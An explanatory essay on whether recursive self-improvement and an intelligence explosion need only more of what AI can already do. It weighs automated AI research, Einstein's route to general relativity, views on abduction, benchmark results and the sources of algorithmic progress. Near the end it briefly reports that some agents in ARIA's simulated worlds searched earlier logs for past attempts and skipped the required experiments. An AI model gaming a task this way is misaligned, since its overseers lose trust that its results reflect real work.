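# Does recursive self-improvement require only more of what AI can already do?

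## The question and the terms it needs

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems improve other AI systems in a loop, so that each generation is better at producing the next. For half a century, RSI was a thought experiment about machines that nobody knew how to build. It is now a company objective. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, a system that would do deep learning research under human supervision.

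AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. People still choose most of the research directions. At OpenAI, they set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that the company's coding agents produce. That fraction is weak evidence by itself, because deciding what to work on takes few words whoever does it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes much the same division of labour in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, one that starts with a definite goal and measure of success, but falls well short of them at choosing goals.

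Models may learn to choose research directions next, as they learned to code. Or choosing directions, which humans still do, may require an ability that models lack and that more of the same training would not give them. The difference matters because full automation of AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

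### Good's argument

The original argument for such an explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
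3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

The premise in question is step 2. It holds in Good's version because he defines his machine as surpassing people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. Real systems surpass people at some intellectual activities and trail them at others, so whether step 2 holds for them depends largely on whether designing better AI is the kind of activity they already do well.

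Good thought the design work would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He also said, in a remark from the same organism.earth collection, that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people had the advantage in imagination. AI development has since taken a different route. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed", produced by repeating a simple optimization step many times with an enormous amount of computing. If that is right, machine design today may depend less on a theorist's insight than Good expected, and more on running a great many experiments.

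Step 4 also has a gap. A better machine is a better designer, but it may face a harder design problem because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. The explosion follows only if the designers improve faster than the problems get harder, although Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

### Three things people call recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) now most often means AI doing AI research. Models write the code, run the experiments and train their successors, which are separate models. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) loosely defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", a definition that partial automation already meets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this partial stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*).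 Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

A system can also edit its own code. An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness comprises instructions, tools, memory and the program that connects them. Some agents rewrite their own harness and keep the versions that perform better, while the model inside can stay unchanged. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine as examples.

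In the science-fiction version of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a model redesigns its own architecture and becomes more efficient while keeping its memories and goals. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this "hard RSI" and says it would be unsurprising if it proved impossible with neural networks. "Easy RSI" just means that laboratories replace human researchers with AI ones. The evidence from 2026 and the companies' plans almost all concern AI research by AI, so most of the question does not depend on whether a model could rewrite its own mind.

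*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a change counts as an improvement only relative to some criterion. That criterion has to stay meaningful while the system changes. Chen and colleagues build their survey of 1,250 papers around this point. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external check, such as a test suite or a proof checker. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria of improvement. Nearly all of the papers study the bounded kind.

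### Three layers of research

One project shows fairly exactly what people still contribute. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of giving a team of Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The project had a floor, which was the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, which was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap that it closed:

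share recovered = (strong model's performance under weak supervision − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing over 800 cumulative hours, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with each other and designed every experiment. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

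The bottom layer of research is carrying out a specified experiment, which means writing the code, training the models, and computing the score. In the supervision project, the agents did all of this.

Choosing what to try is the next level above it. A researcher has to decide which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to stop. Skill at this is usually called research taste. The agents did part of this work, choosing every experiment within the problem but not the problem itself. Anthropic describes a similar progression among its own engineers. A newcomer fixes an export button that someone else reported broken, a more experienced engineer works out why the network slows under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter.

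Unlike those jobs, the top layer, forming a new framework, requires a new concept. In the supervision project, this might have meant concluding that a weak model is a poor stand-in for a human supervisor, then devising another way to study the problem and another measure of success. The set-up didn't call for this, and an agent that tried it would have earned no points under the rubric.

*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) formally distinguishes discovery from ordinary task-solving. It writes an ordinary task as Q = (P, R, G, T, V), where P is the problem, R its representation (the variables and concepts that describe it), G the goal, T the available tools and V the evaluator. A system can solve a very hard task, even in a novel way, without changing any of the five. In discovery, as the paper defines it, the problem, the representation and the method of validation can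 all change. The paper argues that this matters in practice because two explanations may fit every possible reading of the current instrument. Generating more hypotheses or collecting more readings will then never separate them, so someone has to think of a different measurement.

### Three claims that need separate answers

Arguments about RSI tend to run together three claims:

- Claim A: discovery is an extension of abilities that current models already have.
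- Claim B: AI research can advance without whatever ability is missing.
- Claim C: the gains from automated research compound into an intelligence explosion.

Claim A can be true while claim C is false. Suppose AI systems come to equal the best human researchers at everything, including creating new frameworks, and take over AI research completely. The pace of progress then depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues discuss this in terms of the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of doublings in AI efficiency that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings. As an illustration, suppose r = 0.5 (published estimates are higher, though very uncertain), the supply of chips is fixed, and the effective AI workforce grows in proportion to AI efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then needs four times as much new work as the one before, but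 the workforce is only twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though the AI systems are making real discoveries. At r = 1 the doublings arrive at a steady rate, and above 1 they come increasingly fast.

Diminishing returns are one of several things that could slow recursive self-improvement. Another is training time, since a long run can take three months or more and cleverer researchers do not automatically shorten it. In a historical parallel, better computer chips run better chip-design tools, yet keeping up the pace of hardware progress has taken more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues think software could behave differently, because AI would replace people in a growing share of the work. Still, the chip industry shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without an explosion.

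Claim B can also be true while claim A is false. Suppose no model, however large, ever learns to form a new framework. Anthropic's essay contains an argument that this might not matter much. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer, the neural-network architecture behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. A company could leave the rare new framework to people and automate nearly everything else, much as in the supervision project, where people supplied the question and the rubric and the agents did the rest.

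Anthropic also argues that the acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because each researcher would be steering far more work. This is plausible for a while, but how long it lasts depends on how many small improvements a framework can support. If the supply is limited, faster execution uses it up sooner, and progress then stalls until a human has the next idea.

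So if claim A or claim B is true, more of what AI can already do is enough for self-improvement. An intelligence explosion also requires claim C.

### The two views

The extension view is claim A, and its classic defender is Herbert Simon, a psychologist and one of the founders of AI. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon held that a scientist is a problem solver, so discovery needs no theory of its own. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, by Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, pointed to computer programs that found patterns in data with simple rules of thumb and selective search. On this view, what looks from outside like a flash of insight is a long series of ordinary steps, such as noticing a mismatch, borrowing an idea from another field, testing it, and trying again when it fails. Models already do each of these to some degree. Pachocki makes a related point about AI itself, describing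 its new algorithms as largely "discoveries along the path of scaling" and noting that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing. If the ideas that built AI came from able people with enough computers to test them, then able models with enough computers should find the next ones. Past progress also supports the view. Anthropic notes that models once failed to explain why a joke is funny and later got good at it, and suggests that research taste may improve in the same way.

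The distinct-capacity view starts from the fact that Simon's programs did not decide what data to look at or in what terms. Cao and Yang's *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) gives perhaps the most developed version. They argue that solving a problem means searching a space of possible answers, while inventing a concept changes the space. They imagine a model that has never been exposed to mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people, and they ask whether it would form the concept of number, keep it and use it again elsewhere. They answer that no current system does this, apart from programs that build up reusable pieces of code in narrow settings. They think more training of the present kind would not help, because it rewards what an existing check can score, and a new concept may prove its worth only in theories and technologies that do not exist yet. Entropy is one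 of their examples. Philosophers call part of the missing ability abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis that would explain the facts. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes Tom Zahavy's argument that language models have mastered generalizing from data and are fast mastering deduction but have no mechanism for abduction. His example is Einstein's path to general relativity.

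Both views fit the fact that models currently execute research better than they direct it, but they have different implications for what should happen as models grow. If the extension view is right, research taste and the ability to form new frameworks should improve along with everything else, perhaps with a delay. If the distinct-capacity view is right, execution should keep improving while the ability to form new frameworks stays roughly where it is. Anthropic leans towards the extension view but allows that good research judgment might be "a capability that cannot come from scaling up training inputs". In that case, it says, further progress would need a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the Transformer, and people would probably have to come up with it.

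## General relativity as the test of a separate capacity for discovery

People who think discovery requires a separate capacity often point to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Few observations required a new theory, and general relativity replaced the basic concepts of Newton's. Its discovery is also unusually well documented. Einstein's research notes from 1912 and 1913 survive, so historians can follow his work at the stage where he almost succeeded and then went wrong.

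### Einstein's route from 1907 to 1915

Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) covered only observers moving at constant velocity. It also conflicted with Newton's account of gravity as a force that acts instantly at any distance, because in special relativity no influence travels faster than light. Scientific American's *How Einstein Discovered General Relativity amid War, Divorce and Rivalry* recounts that in late 1907 Einstein, still a patent examiner, was startled by the thought that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight.

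The thought made sense of a well-known coincidence. Write m_i for a body's resistance to acceleration, m_g for how strongly gravity pulls on it, and g for the strength of the gravitational field. Newton's laws then give

m_i × acceleration = m_g × g

An object's inertial and gravitational masses could in principle differ. Experiments had shown them to be equal to within about one part in a billion. They therefore cancel, and everything falls at the same rate, but Newton's theory did not explain why they were equal. Einstein's explanation was that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Someone in a sealed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. He worked out from this equivalence principle that gravity should bend light and slow clocks. By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, in which the speed of light varied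 from place to place.

In the summer of 1912 Einstein realized that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which others had developed over the previous decades, and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. The metric would now do the work of Newton's gravitational potential. It consists of ten numbers at each point of spacetime, which fix the distances and times around that point. The two men were looking for an equation of the form

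(something built from the metric and its rates of change) = constant × (density and flow of energy and momentum)

They required the left-hand side to reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak and to respect conservation of energy and momentum. Ideally, it would also keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance.

*The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts* describes how Einstein, early in his work with Grossmann in 1912, examined the correct equations in an approximate form for weak fields and rejected them on physical grounds. He and Grossmann had assumed that a weak, unchanging field would leave space flat and affect only time. The correct equations did not give this result, so they concluded that the equations failed the Newtonian test. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, puts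 the resulting delay at about three years.

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann instead published a theory known as the *Entwurf* ("outline"). According to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012), it already represented gravity by the metric, but its field equations were not generally covariant. Einstein defended the theory for two years, and late in 1914 he produced a flawed argument that its equations were the only possible ones. Mercury's orbit rotates by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and the *Entwurf* equations accounted for only 18 of them.

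In the autumn of 1915 Einstein went back to general covariance. The mathematician David Hilbert was by then working on the same problem, and Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks in November. The third paper derived Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds. He could do this within days of changing his equations because he had already worked through the same calculation for the *Entwurf* theory. The fourth paper contained the final field equations, which in modern form read

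R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, with g_ik as the metric, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

Two of these steps look like leaps. In 1907 Einstein took the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a sign that inertia and gravity were the same phenomenon, and in 1912 he decided that gravity was geometry. He had help with the second from existing mathematics and a friend who knew it. Nearly everything he did from late 1912 to November 1915 looks like search. He tested candidate equations, wrongly rejected one, and took a long time to return to it.

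The 1907 insight was not a reliable guide in that search. The historian of science John Norton, in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, argues that Einstein's principles "could not by themselves have led Einstein to the final theory". The equivalence principle was in tension with the 1912 theory, and Norton finds that the 1913 theory contradicted it. For both theories, Einstein arrived at definite equations by using the conservation of energy and momentum. The familiar story that the theory unfolded from one great insight comes largely from Einstein, whose later account left out most of the false steps. Still, without that insight he would have had little reason to consider curved geometries.

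### Why Zahavy thinks language models cannot jump

The argument that language models have no mechanism for abduction comes from Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
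- Induction gets a rule from cases and their results. These beans are from the bag and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are.
- Abduction guesses at an explanation. These beans are white and so are all the beans in the bag, so perhaps these came from the bag.

Zahavy extends abduction to cases where the explanation is a new rule. The "jump" in his title is Einstein's step from experience to new axioms. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 support his claim about deduction, so the dispute is about induction and abduction.

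Zahavy mainly argues against the idea, which he associates with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is data compression: a good theory is a short program that reproduces many observations. A system that learns this way improves by reducing its errors, but in 1907 Newton's theory had almost none. Astronomers had explained Mercury's odd orbit by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. Zahavy argues that a compressing system would probably have done the same, because adding a planet lengthens the theory only slightly, while curved spacetime makes it more complicated long before it makes anything simpler. Most of the evidence that later confirmed general relativity did not exist yet.

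Even plentiful data may not be enough to discover a law. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), the model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require finding the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about today's language models, which can write down a candidate equation and check it against every system at once.

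Deduction cannot supply axioms either, because it starts from them. But Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive the field equations and Mercury's orbit, and might have caught the mistake about weak fields. He thinks it might also have noticed the contradiction between Newtonian gravity and special relativity, much as it would notice a bug in a program.

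Zahavy thinks models lack "manipulative abduction", which means reaching a hypothesis by acting on an imagined situation. Einstein, for example, pictured a person in an accelerating box and asked what they would feel. According to The Decoder, Zahavy distinguishes this from ordinary abduction, such as a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease, which he accepts that models can do. To go further, he proposes world models, which are AI systems that simulate a physical environment where an agent can intervene, for instance by cutting a lift's cable.

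The argument is strongest on compression and weaker on the claim that nothing pointed to a new theory. A contradiction between two successful theories is a signal, and so is an unexplained equality that holds to one part in a billion, even though it is not a prediction error. A program could look for both. It would then have to pursue an idea for years while the idea made the theory more complicated without improving its predictions. That is very hard, but the difficulty is one of search. The claim about physical simulation rests mainly on Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking, and one physicist's route does not rule out others.

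Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and says the simulation would have to take a different form in mathematics or computer science. This matters for RSI because AI research is mostly computer science. Its experiments run on the same machines as the models, and researchers usually score a new training method within hours or weeks.

### Sutton's objection to supervised learning

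Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the related argument in 2026 that systems trained by supervised learning cannot make novel discoveries. In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer, and training moves the system towards that answer. A language model is trained in roughly this way when it learns to predict the next word of a text. If the model's answer is better than the one in the text, training still counts it as an error.

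In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward that depends on how well it worked, and becomes more likely to do what earned more reward. Nobody has to know the best answer in advance, so the system can find one that no person has thought of. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Zahavy worked on, learned to prove theorems this way, with a proof checker providing the reward.

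Sutton's objection therefore applies fully only to systems that learn from examples alone. Companies train the leading models first to predict text and then with a great deal of reinforcement learning, often on code and mathematics. If what AI systems need is trial and error, the companies already use it, and adding more would mean extending the same training.

Cao and Yang's objection still applies to trial and error, which can reinforce only what the reward measures. In November 1915 Einstein had an excellent reward, since a candidate theory either produced Mercury's 43 arcseconds or did not. But in 1907 the equivalence principle would have received almost no reward. Trial and error also requires the system to find something good occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. The hard case for both Sutton's argument and Zahavy's is therefore an idea whose value shows only after many further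 steps.

### Simon's problem solving and Boden's kinds of creativity

Herbert Simon's reply to claims of this sort was to show how ordinary the steps of a discovery can be. One of the programs he worked on, BACON, rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. The program had two main rules of thumb. If two quantities rise together, look at their ratio; if one rises as the other falls, look at their product. It went as follows:

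1. D and P rise together, so try D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so multiply them to get D²/P.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so multiply those to get D³/P².
4. D³/P² is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's law.

Simon also tested whether people could repeat a famous discovery. Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900 joins two approximations, each accurate at one end of the spectrum. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon describes asking eight colleagues over lunch, without mentioning physics, for a smooth curve that matched each approximation at its own end. Most of them found Planck's formula within minutes.

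But BACON's programmers had already picked out D and P, and Simon had done the same for his lunch companions by turning the physics into a question about curves. Planck himself kept asking why his formula worked, which led him to the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. Simon thought that finding problems and ways to represent them was also search, just in a different space, but he had much less evidence for that.

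The evidence from physics is still thin. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give AI examples of the first two, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but only a question mark for the third. They think AI lacks the ability to ask the right questions or invent the right principles. But they also attribute the recent run of systems that predict without explaining, such as weather models, to human incentives and practical choices. So the lack of AI examples in the third category may be partly due to what people have chosen to build.

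The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a finer division, into three kinds of creativity, in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space, so that people can think things they could not think before. General relativity involved all three. Einstein combined gravity with a branch of geometry, explored the possible equations with Grossmann, and dropped the rule that spacetime is flat and fixed.

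Boden's scheme allows for degrees of transformation, since some rules are more basic than others. Mullainathan describes what may be a small transformation. Zhang reports his view that the AI system that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 made real conceptual progress by introducing small new abstractions, although it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. If models can make small transformations, anyone who thinks discovery requires a separate capacity has to explain why models could not make larger ones, or how large a transformation must be to require that capacity.

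### Is abduction a separate ability?

Peirce described abduction in roughly three steps: a surprising fact is observed; if hypothesis A were true, the fact would be unsurprising; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second step. The pattern explains why someone might take a hypothesis seriously, but not where the hypothesis came from, which is what Zahavy wants to know. "Abduction" therefore names a task, and search might be the process that carries it out.

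The way models fail can help show whether abduction, the invention of explanations, is a separate ability they lack or a harder kind of search. If they lack a separate ability, they should be unable to invent explanations even in small problems, and should not get better at it as their other skills improve. If abduction is a harder kind of search, they should manage small problems but do worse as the number of possible explanations grows and feedback takes longer to arrive.

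The ARC-AGI tests provide some evidence on the small problems. Their creators thought models lacked the ability to work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience, and designed the tests to isolate it. In the earlier versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Zahavy himself accepts that these puzzles need an abductive leap, because two to five examples are too few for statistics. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the system in small game-like worlds with no instructions, where it has to act to discover how the world works and what counts as winning.

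When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

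So a score near zero in March was not a sign of a lasting inability. Either the models gained the ability in eight months of ordinary development, or the test never isolated it. Both possibilities are reasons not to treat a current failure as proof that something is structurally missing. The record is weaker evidence that models could have made Einstein's leap, because a person designed each of these worlds to have rules that a player can find, and the player learns fairly soon whether it has won. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also shows that the software around a model can account for much of its performance.

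In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Eamon Duede and Daniel Friedman question whether discovery needs any special capacity. They argue that discovery consists in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge, whatever abilities the discoverer used. One of their examples is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who as a second-year doctoral student in 1967 noticed a regular signal in the data from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it, but she had discovered pulsars. The argument is persuasive about who deserves credit, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a system will discover, since one that is good at noticing odd signals might still never produce a theory like Einstein's.

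On balance, the evidence suggests that discovering general relativity took a harder search rather than a separate ability. This supports the extension view less than it seems to, because a search can be so large, and give so little feedback along the way, that a system with every relevant skill would not finish it within any realistic budget. In practice, such a system would look the same as one that lacked the ability.

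### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

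A complete 1911 library would contain Einstein's first leap, the equivalence principle, which he published in 1907, as well as his 1911 paper on the bending of light. A model that passed the test would have shown that it could move to geometry and complete the search that took Einstein until 1915. To test the leap that Zahavy considers essential, the library would have to end before the 1907 paper.

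To pass convincingly, a model would have to produce field equations equivalent to Einstein's and derive Mercury's 43 arcseconds from them. The bending of starlight would be a useful further check, because the final theory predicts about twice the value in Einstein's 1911 paper, and a model that only repeated the texts it was given would produce the smaller number. The testers would have to avoid hinting at which facts mattered. They would also have to count every attempt, since a physicist who knows the answer can probably find something like it among ten thousand outputs. Failure would be harder to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

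The main practical problem is leakage, where later knowledge gets into the training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of text dated between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes, but the model's output still included information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to the library catalogue, which dates a journal by its first issue and so let later volumes through the filter. At most 0.6% of the model's answers to questions about events after 1913 showed real knowledge of the event. But even a rare leak could spoil the test, because the field equations of general relativity fit on one line.

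Leakage can also occur after the main training, when developers teach a model to answer questions. The examples they usually use were written by people or other models and contain modern ideas and vocabulary. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by allowing only answers built from words in the historical documents.

The attempts so far have used weak models. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one on text from before 1900 and gave it physical puzzles of the period, along with Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. Zhang reports that one of its outputs described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to light quanta. The model did not take the idea further, and mostly imitated the style of old physics texts. Because Hla had supplied the lift thought experiment, the model's failure on general relativity cannot be explained by a missing first leap.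 It failed to develop the theory from that starting point, which is the part Zahavy expects language models to handle.

On the harder of two sets of school science questions that Luo and colleagues used, Hla's GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about what guessing would give. TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. Testing a system that cannot do school science will not show much about whether language models can revise physics.

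More training text would help, but only a limited amount survives from before 1911, and modern models learn from far more. A fair test may need models that learn more from less text, or a method that doesn't rely on the historical record. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has tried the second approach, using simulated worlds whose hidden rules an AI agent has to discover by experiment. Those rules aren't in any library, but leakage also occurred there. When agents could access earlier logs, some searched them for previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

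## The transformer and the small steps between breakthroughs in AI research

AI research may seldom need a new theory like general relativity. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark asked whether the field is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and mostly favored Lego. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. Like Anthropic, he sees a loop between breakthroughs in which researchers scale up a system and fix what breaks. Much of their other work is rerunning existing experiments with different settings.

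Clark borrows Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Models are already very good at the hard work, so he expects that even fairly uncreative ones could improve themselves, though more slowly than ones that have new ideas. He thinks there is an over 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Anthropic adds that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get results.

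Incremental work may also achieve more in AI than in other sciences. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers optimize systems directly for the measures they use to judge them, so a system can keep improving even if nobody has a mature theory of why it works. Medical researchers can't iterate against a benchmark in that way, for practical and ethical reasons.

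This is the argument for claim B, that AI research can advance without whatever ability models lack. Research can almost certainly make some progress without radical ideas. How much is harder to judge and depends on what radical ideas contributed in the past. Clark and Anthropic name the same two radical ideas, the transformer and mixture-of-experts models.

### Where the transformer and mixture-of-experts came from

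Before 2017 the best translation programs were mostly recurrent neural networks, commonly a type called long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary from each word to the next. In 2014 researchers added a mechanism called attention, which let the program draw on every word of the original as it wrote each word of the translation, giving more weight to the relevant ones. But the program still read sequentially, and because each step needed the result of the one before, extra processors could not speed it up much.

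Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and threw out the recurrence. In their transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The word's new representation is then a weighted average of the values:

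new representation of word i = sum over all words j of (weight of j for i) × (value of j)

The network can do this for every word of the original at the same time. On an English-to-German test that measures how closely a translation matches human ones, the transformer scored 28.4, more than 2 points above the previous best. It also took much less time to train.

Nearly all the parts of the transformer already existed. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) describes how it replaced the recurrent layers with attention in an existing design, where one half of the network processes the sentence and the other half produces the translation. Sequential processing was a known bottleneck, and *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) identifies it as the problem the transformer addressed. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024)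 calls the attempt to translate with attention alone "a natural line of investigation".

That is easier to say in hindsight. Between 2015 and 2017, most researchers in the area were modifying attention or applying it to new tasks, and few tried removing everything around it. In Margaret Boden's terms, the transformer combined familiar ideas and also dropped the rule that a network has to go through a sentence in order. But its inventors had a much easier search than Einstein did, because they knew what was slow and could train a model and check its translation score.

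Mixture-of-experts has an even longer history. An ordinary "dense" network uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to process every word. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of the network into many smaller networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. The model can therefore have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, but nobody had the hardware to use large numbers of experts until early 2017, when a Google team led by Noam Shazeer, who also worked on the transformer, put them between LSTM layers. Engineers later built them into transformers.

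If these are AI's radical ideas, they are much closer to existing work than general relativity was. To find the next one, a model might need less of whatever ability Einstein had.

### How much came from a few large changes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to divide past progress among the innovations behind it. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language models in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less computing than those of 2012 to reach the same performance. They then trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes altered the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. All of the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9, although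 multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7.

Much of the missing progress appeared when they made the models larger. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and fitted a curve to each:

prediction error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing, 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, A is a constant, and α measures how quickly the rest of the error falls. The researchers found α = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. It rose from 7.9 times to 29 times within the experiments, and the researchers estimated it at about 77 times for the largest models of 2017.

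Extending the curves to 2023 gave the following breakdown. Because the gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of one gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain (log 352 / log 3,360 = 0.72).

| Change | Reduction in computing needed | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
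| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row refers to a correction known as Chinchilla scaling. Developers have to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan favoured larger models, partly because its experiments were too small. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues class both this correction and the transformer as large changes whose value depends on scale, and together the two make up 88% of the total. In Clark's argument, however, the correction counts as perspiration, because it was a more careful, and expensive, measurement of a known quantity. So the share that came from a new idea is nearer 72%.

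The breakdown also depends heavily on scale. For a small training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about a 20-fold gain, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

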